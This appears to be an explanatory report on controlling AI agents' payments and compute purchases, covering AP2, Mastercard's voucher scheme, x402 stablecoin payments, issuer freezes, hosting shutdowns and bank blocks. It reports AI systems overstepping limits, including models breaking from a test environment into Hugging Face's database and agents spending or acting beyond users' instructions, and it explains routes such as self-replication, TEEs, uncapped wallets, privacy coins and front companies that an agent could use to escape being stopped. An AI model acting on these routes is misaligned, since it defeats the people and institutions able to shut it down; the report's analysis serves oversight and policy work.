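# Controlling AI agents' payments and acquisition of computing power

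## How an AI agent pays, where it runs and who can stop it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions without a person approving each step. The first widely used agents searched the web or wrote code, and a person paid the bills. Agents can now pay some bills themselves. They hold money, buy data and services from other companies' software, and rent computers, including ones they could run on. Whether anyone can stop such an agent after its release depends on what it pays with, whom it pays and who operates the computers it runs on.

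*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce by agents, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as software that keeps assets or payment instruments over time, plans and carries out transactions without human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks and other agents. It uses "wallet" to mean a cryptocurrency account, a balance that a company keeps on the agent's behalf, or permission to charge somebody's card. It grades autonomy from 0 to 3. At level 0 the agent only gives advice, at level 1 it carries out types of transaction that a person has approved in advance, at level 2 it acts within a policy that people review now and then, and at level 3 people set only the goals and limits. Control gets hard at levels 2 and 3, where nobody checks individual payments as they go out.

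### One purchase, link by link

Suppose an agent on a developer's small server needs a larger machine for an hour. It has to go through several companies to get one. Each is a point of control, meaning a party or device that can refuse, limit, reverse or end what the agent does.

The agent's software first sends the model a description of the task, and the model responds that the next step is to rent a machine. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. Training, which produces the model, is a separate and far larger job. An agent needs inference at every step but doesn't need further training, so halting new training runs would not affect agents already at work. Whoever runs the inference can end the agent's work by refusing its requests.

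The software around the model turns the model's answers into actions. It keeps the agent's memory and passwords and sends requests to other companies. The developer can shut down this software or withdraw the passwords, and so can the host, meaning whoever operates the computers that run the agent or its model.

Compute Lease's *Per-second VM leases, paid for by the agent* describes a small service, still in preview, that rents Linux machines to agents. The agent requests a machine, and the seller's server replies with a price using HTTP 402, a web status code that means "payment required". The same code is used by x402, an open protocol through which software pays web servers, usually in crypto. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* contrasts this way of paying with the older one, in which a customer must first open an account, add a payment method and get an access key.

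Compute Lease accepts USDC, a stablecoin, which is a crypto token that a company keeps at the value of a currency, usually by holding reserves. The agent may keep its USDC in a self-custodial wallet, which only the holder of a secret key controls. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can disable such a wallet at the network level, but Circle, the company behind USDC, can block the tokens at a given address. This is called an issuer freeze. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) confirms that Circle and its rival Tether freeze tokens at the request of sanctions authorities.

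The payment then goes through Tempo, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement). If the agent had paid by card, a bank or card network could have refused the charge or reversed it later. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. A blockchain has no such intermediary, and Wu (2026) points out in *Where AI meets blockchain* that its payments cannot be undone.

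If the money in that wallet began as ordinary dollars, it probably passed through an exchange, and governments have applied most of their crypto rules to exchanges. Allen and colleagues trace this to 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, which treats exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters but does not treat ordinary users that way. Money transmitters must establish who a customer is before serving them, a check often called KYC, for "know your customer". An agent that both earns and spends crypto may never use an exchange.

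Compute Lease resells computers that belong to the hosting company Hetzner, so either company can cut this agent off. Hetzner's customer is presumably Compute Lease, however, and Hetzner may not know whose agent is on the machine. If neither company intervenes, the lease runs until the agent releases the machine or the money runs out, and any unspent money goes back to the payer. The state can also order a bank to freeze an account, a host to disconnect a machine or the police to seize a server, provided that the party is within its reach.

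The same purchase works quite differently when an agent makes it through an account. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could open accounts with it, buy domain names and put software online through a system it had designed with the payment company Stripe. The agent picks a service from a catalogue, Stripe vouches for the identity of the person behind the agent, and Cloudflare opens an account in that person's name. Stripe then passes Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees a card number. The person must accept Cloudflare's terms and may have to approve some steps, but need not fill in any forms. Stripe shows Fly.io among the other participants, a hosting company that one of its executives describes as a place where people already run their agents. An agent can therefore use this system to buy the kind of hosting that agents run on, but every purchase is tied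 to a named person.

### Five things that "stopping" can mean

People who say that someone could "stop" an agent may have any of five actions in mind.

| Action | Who can take it | When it acts | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping spending | Owner, payment company, a wallet with built-in limits | Before the money moves | Yes, by raising the cap |
| Refusing a payment | Bank, card network, exchange, seller | Before the money moves | Yes, and the agent can try another seller |
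| Freezing funds | Bank, exchange, stablecoin issuer | After the agent has the money, before it spends it | Yes, by lifting the freeze |
| Ending hosting or model access | Host, reseller, model provider | Usually after the agent has paid | Yes, if a copy of the agent's files survives |
| Seizing or switching off hardware | Data-centre owner, state | Usually after the agent has paid | Switching off, yes; seizure, slowly or never |

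Caps take the least effort of these to set up, and Wu reports that most deployments have them, along with lists of permitted actions. A cap written into an agent's instructions holds only as long as the agent follows them. Stripe enforces its limit outside the agent. Cloudflare explains that, by default, an agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider, so an agent that bought from ten providers could spend $1,000 a month without exceeding the default limit.

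Allen and colleagues distinguish preventive limits, such as caps on amounts and on the number of transactions, from circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when its spending speeds up or its behaviour departs from what its operator declared. A circuit breaker trips only after bad behaviour has begun, so some money may already have gone out. The owner may be able to recover that money if it was sent over a card network, but on a blockchain the owner can only protect what is left.

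Freezes work only on money that a company issues or holds, which includes stablecoins and bank deposits but not bitcoin in a self-custodial wallet. Someone must also know which address to freeze. Mixers make that address harder to identify by pooling many people's deposits so that withdrawals are hard to link to them. Privacy coins such as Monero also make it harder, because they hide the sender, recipient and amount by design.

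Ending the hosting is a stronger measure than anything on the payment side, because it works on a rich agent as well as on a poor one. Qu and colleagues make this plain with a scale of their own. At their first level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computers, and shutting down the process or revoking the passwords ends the matter. At the second, the agent is self-funding: it earns revenue and pays its own running costs. They write the condition as

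E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over a day or a week, and the costs are those of inference, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Their own examples suggest how tight this is. One model developer reports running costs of about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week without pause. One builder reported on LinkedIn that his agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Those are different systems and both figures are self-reported, but put together they leave roughly $30 a week for everything else.

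An agent that meets this standard can no longer be stopped by a sponsor who quits paying, but its host can still shut it down, whatever its balance. Allen and colleagues make the same complaint about the marketing of crypto wallets for agents, saying that a wallet lets an agent transact without asking permission but does nothing to keep its servers running.

At the third level, the agent can start copies of itself with other hosts. It then persists if it brings new copies online faster than hosts take them down, which Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. A single host that acts within minutes achieves little if the others take weeks. At the fourth level, the agent can also change its own methods and code as conditions change. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent that had reached this level.

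An accidental outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 gives some idea of what shutting down a data centre can stop. Wu recounts that it took down Coinbase, Robinhood and several other crypto platforms within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. The two ledgers don't depend on any single machine, but the companies through which most people use them depended on Amazon's cloud. An agent that runs on one rented server is vulnerable in the same way as those companies.

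Switching off hardware is the least precise way to stop an agent, since it may also cut off other customers on the same machines, but it is also the hardest to escape. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which argues for letting agents trade and pay for themselves on blockchains, concedes that an agent cannot run without computing power and energy. Because few firms make advanced AI chips, hardware also gives governments leverage that software does not.

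### Whose model, on whose machine

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, to themselves and sell access over the internet. Each time an agent built on a closed model needs to decide something, it sends a request to the developer or to a cloud company working with the developer. The provider can therefore cut off the agent by closing one account, even if the agent runs on a server the provider doesn't know about, in a country where the provider has no office. The agent could try to return under another name or through a reseller, but it would still depend on the same provider or its partners to run the model.

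An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run. Its developer may set rules for its use but has no technical means of enforcing them on a copy on someone else's machine. When an agent is built on such a model, whoever runs the copy can deny it inference, not the developer.

An agent may run its own model on a rented machine. prim.sh, a small seller that takes x402 payments, lists a basic server at about 1 cent an hour and one with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that AI models run on, at $1.10 an hour. The basic server is enough for the software around a model, but the model itself needs the GPU server, and a single GPU of that size holds only a fairly small model. Buying inference from someone else is simpler. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design work about agents that outlive their owners, points to Venice.ai, which sells inference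 on open-weight models for cryptocurrency, without accounts. The seller can still refuse to serve, but it would struggle to refuse one particular agent because it doesn't ask who its customers are.

Two technologies weaken the remaining controls. One is the decentralised GPU market, where many independent owners rent out processors, usually for crypto, and a program on a blockchain may match buyers with machines. No single owner can cut an agent off from all of them. These markets are smaller than their listings suggest. Wu found that one of them, io.net, listed 327,000 registered devices, of which roughly 2,000 to 7,000 were active on a typical day.

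The other technology is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. An agent inside one can create its own secret keys, and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), another speculative design paper, stresses that not even the person who launched the agent can extract them or sign in its place. A TEE keeps the machine's owner from taking the agent's money, but the owner can still switch the machine off, so the paper overstates what the hardware does when it describes such agents as ones that nobody can stop. An agent in a TEE is hard to stop only if it also has copies, or the means to start them, somewhere else.

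### Overspending, release and escape

People often use the term "runaway agents" for any of three situations, and the same point of control can be very useful in one and worthless in another.

The most ordinary case is an authorised agent that spends too much or buys the wrong thing. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) compares such agents to genies that grant wishes literally. For example, an agent told to save money on a phone plan might simply cancel it. The owner wants the agent to stop and the accounts are in the owner's name, so every party in the chain has a reason to help. But the owner may not find out until the bill arrives, and spending caps and refundable payments protect against that.

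An agent that someone has deliberately released without an operator has no owner to shut it down. Somebody else must want it stopped and must persuade a host or an issuer to act. Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, runs such agents in TEEs. They hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue crypto tokens to cover their costs and produce successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes how responsibility is spread across model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders. Allen and colleagues ask who would legally count as the operator, since applying the law depends on identifying one.

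Developers can also release agents only partly from their control. Qu and colleagues describe agents whose copies all share one wallet with their developer, who could cut off their funds by emptying it. They expect such arrangements to appear before fully independent agents because developers like to be paid. For agents that no one controls, they suggest that the law should allow the agent's funds to be frozen or seized, and that anyone who materially helped or profited should remain liable. Their proposal relies on control over payments, which is weakest where the agent holds assets that no company issues.

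The third situation is an agent that has escaped its developer. Such an agent is rogue, meaning that it acts outside what its developer and operator authorised, whatever the reason. An overspending agent can also go rogue, for example by breaking into an airline's website to book the flight it was told to book. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* describes two forms of escape: the model may copy itself to outside hardware, or it may run without authorisation inside the developer's own data centre. In the second form the agent buys nothing, so banks, issuers and sellers have no role. The developer is the only host that can shut the agent down, and must first notice that it is running. An agent can also do harm outside its test environment while its model stays on the developer's machines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*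 recounts how OpenAI's models got from a test environment into the production database of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Allen and colleagues call both released and escaped agents "unstoppable autonomous agents". The term fits both equally well once they are running on many machines. Before then, stopping them depends on different people. An escaped agent has a developer who knows the model and badly wants it back, while a released agent may have a creator who took care not to be found. An escaped agent may also run on computers it has broken into. It then has no computing bill, so capping, refusing or freezing its payments won't stop it.

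## Bank and card payments by AI agents

When an agent pays by card or from a bank account, it spends the money of a person or company whose identity a bank has already checked. The simplest method is to give the agent a card number or password without further controls. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking him first. Google and Mastercard have each designed a way to give an agent narrower permission than a card number or password does.

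### A signed mandate in AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards. Google said in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it did this to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. AP2 is built on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to do. Each purchase needs two. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how the user is paying, and the companies on the card side check it. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, explains that each mandate starts "open", with conditions such as a budget and the permitted cards, and becomes "closed" once it covers one amount for one finished cart.

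AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants to buy a pair of shoes as soon as the price drops below $100, without watching for the drop. The agent repeats the task back to the user and drafts two open mandates. The user reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code, never a language model, and signs them after a fingerprint or similar check. The mandates contain a key that ties them to this agent, and they should also have an expiry date. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends the earliest date that still gives the agent time to finish the task.

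Suppose the price then falls to $95. The merchant sends the agent a signed description of the cart, and the agent fills in closed mandates for that cart and signs them with its own key. Each closed mandate includes a hash of the signed cart, a short code computed from its contents that would no longer match if anyone changed the shoes or the price. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the user's card details. If $95 is within the limit, the credential provider releases a payment credential for this purchase. The agent passes that credential to the merchant with the checkout mandates, and the charge goes to the bank that issued the card.

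Several parties can refuse along the way:

| Party | What it checks | What it does if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, and the card network where one is involved | The payment meets the user's conditions, such as the budget | Releases no payment credential |
| Merchant | The cart is the one it signed, and it meets the user's conditions | Rejects the checkout |
| Merchant's payment processor | The credential covers this cart | Does not process the charge |
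| Card issuer | Its usual approval, and it may ask the user to confirm | Declines the charge |

The limit doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires every check to run in ordinary code, not a language model, even at a company that uses one for other things. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to pay $400 for the shoes, the credential provider should reject the payment.

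The protection is weaker if one company does several of these jobs, which AP2 allows. The firm that supplies the agent may also supply the trusted surface and the payment credentials, and the user then relies on that firm to check its own product. The rule against using one open mandate for several purchases is also weak. The agent must not present a second cart until it has received a rejection for the first, but this depends on the agent obeying, and AP2's designers don't trust the agent. A careful credential provider would therefore keep its own record of what it has already approved.

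An agent can also follow a mandate exactly and still buy the wrong shoes. If the request is vague, the merchant can require the user to return and confirm the purchase, but may be reluctant to do so because it wants to make the sale.

The AP2 specification has no step for revoking a mandate that the user has signed, so the mandate lasts until it expires. A user who changes their mind before then can try asking the credential provider or the card issuer to stop the agent's purchases, since the agent needs both for each one. Blocking the card would work, but it would also stop the user's own purchases with it. After a purchase, the mandates and receipts together show what the user signed and what the merchant sold, which is useful evidence in a dispute. AP2 leaves it to others to decide how the dispute is resolved.

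### Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines

AP2's checks suit a purchase like a pair of shoes but would be cumbersome for an agent that makes hundreds of small purchases an hour. Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines in June for payments as small as fractions of a cent. In one of its examples, a florist's agent buys a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages within a set budget.

Mastercard describes four steps. The agent finds suppliers and presents a plan with an estimated budget. The business approves the plan and sets a spending limit, which can be funded by card, stablecoins or credit. A program on a blockchain records the approval. The agent then pays each supplier with a signed voucher. Suppliers save up the vouchers and redeem them later, and Mastercard guarantees payment.

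Mastercard gave developers early access to its AI agent payment service on 20 October 2026, while it was still a pilot. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes the accompanying demonstration. Hype, a marketing agency, asked an agent to prepare a campaign for a new protein bar and approved a budget. The agent bought social-media research from AIsa and eight images through Cloudflare, making nine payments, presumably one for the research and one for each image. Each time, the seller requested payment over x402, checked the agent's voucher and delivered.

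These payments carried the Mastercard name but settled on a blockchain called Base, and Coinbase supplied the wallet infrastructure that funded the agent. They therefore belong with stablecoin payments over x402 rather than with ordinary card payments. As with card payments, there was a named customer, Hype, which had agreed to a maximum amount.

A voucher works like a cheque: the seller accepts it now and cashes it later. To keep the agent within its budget, somebody has to add up the vouchers across all the sellers before the agent writes the next one. Mastercard promises that software will enforce the limits but doesn't identify the company that keeps the running total. In the pilot, the most likely candidate is BVNK, a stablecoin firm that Mastercard bought in August, because it acted as the agent's wallet. The pilot involved nine payments to two sellers, so a mistake would have cost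 little. If an agent made thousands of payments an hour, a total that was even a few minutes out of date could allow a fair amount of overspending.

Mastercard doesn't describe a step for revoking permission either. A business that can set a limit can presumably lower it to zero. That would stop new vouchers but probably wouldn't cancel ones that sellers had already accepted, since Mastercard's guarantee exists so that sellers can deliver before the money arrives.

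### The bank blocks of October 2026

Mandates and vouchers only help when the agent presents one. Some bank customers instead gave an agent their username and password. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, the news site Axios reported on 22 October 2026 that US banks were detecting agents inside customer accounts, and two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that large banks were blocking them.

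The banks acted separately, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that their measures differ. Morgan Stanley has blocked outside agents from its platforms. Bank of America is restricting them, and its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers can give approved services read-only access to their data. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that log in with customers' passwords, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. The brokerage Charles Schwab also blocks agents, including Meta's Muse, and is building a connection that would let them read balances but not move money.

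The most serious allegation, from unnamed sources cited by Axios, is that some agents had contacted bank call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money, and the reports don't establish that unauthorised transfers were widespread. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. A banking source cautioned Reuters against calling an agent's access to an account unauthorised when the customer had handed over the password. The customer had approved the agent even if the bank had not, so logging in did not by itself make the agent rogue.

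It is hard to say how many agents get past banks' controls. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. He said the number was low because few people use agents for their finances, and he may be right. But Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, and Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* reports that banks find agents harder to tell from humans when the agents use customers' own logins.

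Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* points out that a capable agent could keep moving a customer's idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest, and banks rely on that cash as a cheap source of funds. The safety worries may still be valid, but the blocks are weak evidence of how dangerous the agents are, because the banks might have wanted to block agents anyway.

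### Arizona's criminal investigation

On 18 November 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026), her office is looking into whether somebody is breaking Arizona law on an ongoing basis. Mayes declined to name the other companies. She said her office had been in touch with Arizona banks, but did not say which ones or what they had told her.

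Very little has been established. Mayes has brought no charges, and the investigation may well end without any. She has not publicly identified a bank that an agent entered, an agent that did so or a customer who lost money. "Infiltration" could mean that agents broke into a bank's systems or that customers logged the agents in themselves, which is mostly what the October reports described. An AI company would bear much more responsibility in the first case.

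California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI two days earlier, alleging that it developed a dangerous product without adequate safety procedures. The lawsuit followed reports that OpenAI's models had carried out cyberattacks on their own, so it isn't evidence that agents got into banks either.

### Know your agent

A bank that checks a customer's identity at account opening learns very little about who or what will be using the account years later. A check at the time of payment can establish which agent is asking, whom it acts for and whether its permission covers that payment. Proposals for such checks are often called "know your agent", after "know your customer".

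Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has proposed one of the more detailed versions. On 3 July 2026 it published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a paper written with eight companies including JPMorgan Chase, HSBC, Visa, Mastercard and Circle. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) describes its four components. An identity layer confirms what the agent is and what it may do, a repository holds the agent's rules, an engine checks each proposed action against those rules, and a log records every decision. The engine allows the action, allows it but flags it for review, holds it for human approval, or denies it.

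Suppose a company lets its agent pay suppliers up to $5,000 at a time, and the agent tries to send $4,900 to a supplier the company has never used. The identity check at account opening wouldn't stop the payment, because the company is who it said it was, and neither would the cap, because the amount is below the limit. Under SAFR, the bank could have a rule that holds first payments to new suppliers until someone at the company approves them.

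SAFR is not binding. MAS told Singapore's parliament in August that it was still finalising its broader guidelines on AI risk, which will cover agents and are intended to set principles rather than fixed technical rules. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 16 November financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised the same two issues: how to hold banks accountable for the agents they deploy, and how a bank can know whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

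Customers' agents are harder for a bank to control than its own. A bank knows which agents it has deployed, but it knows about a customer's agent only if the agent identifies itself or the bank's software detects it. An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer, so a system for verifying agents' identities has no agent credentials to check.

### Could banks and card networks govern agents?

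Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations, proposes much more than checking permissions. He argues that the financial system could become a general means of controlling AI agents. The blog publishes contributors' own views, which are not necessarily the Bank's.

Many proposals for controlling AI focus on the chips that developers need for training. A finished model can still become much more capable when somebody connects it to tools, and Denton thinks money may be a crucial one. An agent with money can hire people, advertise or buy computers to copy itself onto. Money is also easy to measure, and it passes through a fairly small number of banks, card networks and payment firms that can see and block transactions. Governments already use these firms to enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules. If agents come to rely on the same firms, Denton reasons, cutting off their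 access would amount to a "kill switch".

Denton suggests several rules to put this into practice. Agent-controlled wallets would have to be registered, and regulators could limit how much agents spend or what they buy. Payment firms would flag unusual activity by agents, and the authorities would be given powers in advance to cut agents off in an emergency. Humans would keep their present financial freedom, which would create a two-tier system. Denton likes that regulators could undo all of these rules if the fears turn out to be exaggerated.

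Much of this is sensible, but he overstates how much an agent needs money. He writes that, at least in today's economy, AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale". But the OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face did so by breaking in, and no bank could have stopped them by declining a payment. He is more careful about crypto, replying that most meaningful economic activity still touches the regulated system and that even an agent with crypto needs an exchange to turn it into ordinary money. However, an agent that both earns and spends crypto doesn't need to convert it.

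A more basic problem with the two-tier system is that someone has to know which payments come from agents. An agent using a human's login is in the human tier, so registration, caps and emergency powers aimed at agents don't apply to it. The bank can still freeze the account, which works as well on software as on a person, but first someone has to notice that something is wrong with that account among millions.

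A front company is even harder to spot. It is a legal customer, and a bank would not find it odd for a company's software to make payments at all hours. If the people named in its documents are real, the check at account opening may work as intended and still miss who, or what, decides where the money goes. Denton doesn't discuss borrowed logins or front companies, but he says enforcement need not be perfect so long as it creates enough friction. It would create some here, because a rogue agent would need a willing human, a deceived one or a false identity, and each would give investigators something to find.

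A better defence of his argument than the kill switch is that every bank account has a named holder. If that holder is liable for whatever the agent does, the bank doesn't need to work out whether a human or a program sent a payment. The holder also has good reason to set low limits, read the statements and shut the agent down when it misbehaves. The directors of a front company would have to answer for its payments too. This is a strong reply in the case of an ordinary agent that overspends, and it needs no new technology.

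But the law has not settled whether the account holder is liable. Denton himself says liability could fall on the person who deploys the agent, the developer who made it or the platform that hosts it. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase are rewriting their customer terms to clarify who bears the loss. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. A New York enforcement attorney argued there that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. Account holders would then have less reason to monitor their agents, while the AI provider, which can cut the agent off if the model is closed, would have more.

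Liability also takes time to enforce, and it deters only people who have something to lose. Someone who lends their name to a front company for a fee may have too little money to be worth suing, and a customer whose login an agent is misusing may be its victim. The bank can freeze either account once it has identified it. A customer will probably alert the bank to the misuse after reading the next statement, but a front company will never report its own account.

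## Stablecoin payments over x402

A seller that takes x402 payments may know its customer only as a wallet address, whereas a bank account has a named holder even when an agent uses it. Coinbase and Cloudflare developed the protocol, which launched in May 2025. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that maintains open software, now looks after it. Nearly all the money moves as USDC, so Circle, which issues USDC, can block it, but someone has to tell Circle which wallet to block.

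### One payment, from request to delivery

Suppose an agent is buying a page of market data that costs one cent. Its software requests the page from the seller's server, much as a browser would. The seller sees the internet address the request came from, which often belongs to a hosting company, and anything else the agent's software put in the request. The agent has no account that the seller could close, but the seller can ignore requests from that address.

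The server replies "402 Payment Required" and gives a price, an address to pay, and the tokens and blockchains it accepts. Circle explains in its developer guide that a seller can list several payment methods, and the buyer's software picks one it can use. The agent can also stop here without paying if the price is too high.

If the agent goes ahead, its wallet signs a permission to move an exact sum to the seller's address. In an example from the documentation of Avalanche, a blockchain that supports x402, the permission covers one cent in USDC and expires after 65 seconds. A company that runs the agent's wallet can refuse to sign, and may know who opened the wallet. With a self-custodial wallet, only the key holder can refuse.

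The seller receives the signed permission and usually passes it to a facilitator, a service that checks payments and submits them to the blockchain. Coinbase's *x402 Facilitator* calls these two functions "verify" and "settle". According to RaidGuild's *How x402 Works*, verification covers the recipient, amount, time window, wallet balance and signature. None of these checks establishes who the payer is, but the facilitator knows the wallet's address, can look up its past payments on the public ledger, and can refuse suspicious addresses. If a check fails, the seller sends a new 402 reply and no money moves.

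If the checks succeed, the facilitator submits the payment and pays the network fee. It can't raise the amount or send the money elsewhere, because the signature fixes both the amount and the recipient. The payment then reaches the USDC contract, the blockchain program that records who owns which tokens. The contract moves the cent unless Circle has blocked either address. PayAI, which also runs a facilitator, sends the seller a receipt that identifies the payer by wallet address.

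Finally, the seller delivers the page. It could keep the cent and deliver nothing, and the agent would have no card network to handle a dispute. Sellers can also go unpaid if they deliver before the money arrives. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 377 problems that developers reported in software for agents that use blockchains. It found that projects dealt with payment failures by withholding the service until settlement succeeded.

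Facilitators seem the best placed of these parties to restrict agents' payments, but a refusal works only if sellers are willing to lose the customer. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 facilitators and found that one relayed 63.54% of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that also carried Mastercard's pilot. If that facilitator refused a wallet, the wallet would lose access to many sellers at once. But those sellers could switch to another facilitator or, according to Circle's guide, check and submit payments themselves.

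Once the agent has signed, no person can hold the payment for review, because, as Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a report by the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, the sequence has no confirmation step or review queue. People can declare which agent addresses they own in public registries. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities in the main one, ERC-8004, in August 2026. But declaring ownership is voluntary, most participants don't do it, and nobody verifies the claims.

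x402 has a variant called "upto" for sellers that charge by use and can't name an exact price in advance. The payer signs for a maximum, and the seller's side decides the charge afterwards. Fireblocks' *x402 facilitator integration* warns that the protocol doesn't otherwise limit the charge. An agent that signs for $10 could pay $10 for a cent's worth of data. This is a small problem so far, because hardly anyone uses the variant. Ling and colleagues found 259 listings that offered it, 185 of them from one address that had never settled a payment on Base.

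### Spending caps in agents' wallets

In AP2, the company that supplies the card details checks each purchase against the user's budget. In x402, neither the seller nor the facilitator knows the budget, so the wallet, or whatever controls it, has to enforce the cap before the wallet signs.

Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets in February 2026. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that users can cap spending per session and limit the size of individual transactions. Anyone who can act as the user can presumably raise these limits, including an agent that has been given the login for the wallet's settings. The limits are much safer if the agent can request payments but cannot access the settings.

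A limit on transaction size does little by itself to restrict total spending. The average x402 payment is about 26 cents, based on TRM's totals, so an agent with a $1 limit could make 10,000 average payments and spend about $2,600 without exceeding it. The session cap limits the total within a session, but it presumably resets with each new one. An agent with a $50 cap could spend $1,200 a day if it could open a new session every hour. Whoever sets the cap should therefore also decide who may start a session.

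Hodge sees the same difficulty in payment companies' monitoring. Agents' payments are smaller than nearly every value threshold, but so frequent that they exceed nearly every limit on the number of payments. A rule that flagged payments over $1,000 would miss them, and one that flagged customers making more than a hundred payments a day would flag almost every busy agent.

Wallet software also has ordinary faults. Missing security controls were the most common problem in the reports that Jin and colleagues studied. Where an agent could authorise things it shouldn't, projects removed its ability to sign or added a confirmation step. Projects gave a substantive response to 205 of the 376 reported problems and no visible response to 78.

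Spending caps are meant to protect owners from their own agents. Someone who releases an agent on purpose can give it a wallet with no cap, and an agent that holds its own key can create a new wallet at any time. Stopping either of them requires a party that can act without the key.

### Freezing tokens at an address

Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the USDC an agent holds. The USDC contract keeps a list of blocked addresses and checks it before every transfer. Once Circle adds an address, the holder can no longer move the tokens there, even with a valid signature. The agent can't get around this by changing sellers or facilitators, because every USDC payment goes through the same contract.

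This gives Circle more power over x402 than anyone else. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money that had moved through known facilitators ($52.47 million of $52.68 million) was in USDC, and that nearly every seller in the catalogue asks for it. An agent that can't use USDC can currently buy almost nothing over x402.

Circle freezes tokens when it has a legal reason to. For example, sanctions administered by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, can trigger a freeze, as can federal warrants to seize stablecoins held by third parties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Rules the Treasury proposed in April 2026 would require a freeze only if the order identifies the coins or the wallet with "reasonable particularity" (Mondaq, *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act's Requirements*). If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had held money, an order to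 freeze "the attackers' funds" would have achieved nothing until an investigator connected the attack to particular addresses.

That investigation probably accounts for most of the delay. Blocking an address takes one blockchain transaction, which completes in seconds. Before that, somebody has to notice the agent, find its wallet, persuade a court or an agency to act and get the order to the issuer. Even a cooperative judge and a well-prepared prosecutor are likely to need hours, and a complicated case could take weeks.

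Software can empty a wallet much faster than that. Ling and colleagues describe an operator that funded a wallet and got the money back through x402 payments 16 seconds later. They don't suggest that the operator was evading anybody, but a rogue agent could presumably move its money as quickly. A freeze is therefore most useful against a wallet that has accumulated money. An agent that spends its income as it arrives has little to freeze, though a block on its address would also catch whatever customers sent there later.

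Freezing USDC also doesn't stop an agent that has already traded it for another asset. If an agent trades 500 USDC for bitcoin, the USDC then belongs to whoever sold the bitcoin. Circle could freeze those tokens, but that would hurt a trader who may have done nothing wrong, and the agent would keep its bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it. Unless an exchange holds the bitcoin, investigators can only trace it on the public ledger and wait for it to reach a company that will cooperate. Mixers and privacy coins make tracing harder.

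An agent that moved its money out of USDC, however, would have to buy USDC again before it could pay x402 sellers, and Circle could block the new address if anyone identified it in time. The agent could avoid this only by dealing with sellers that take bitcoin directly.

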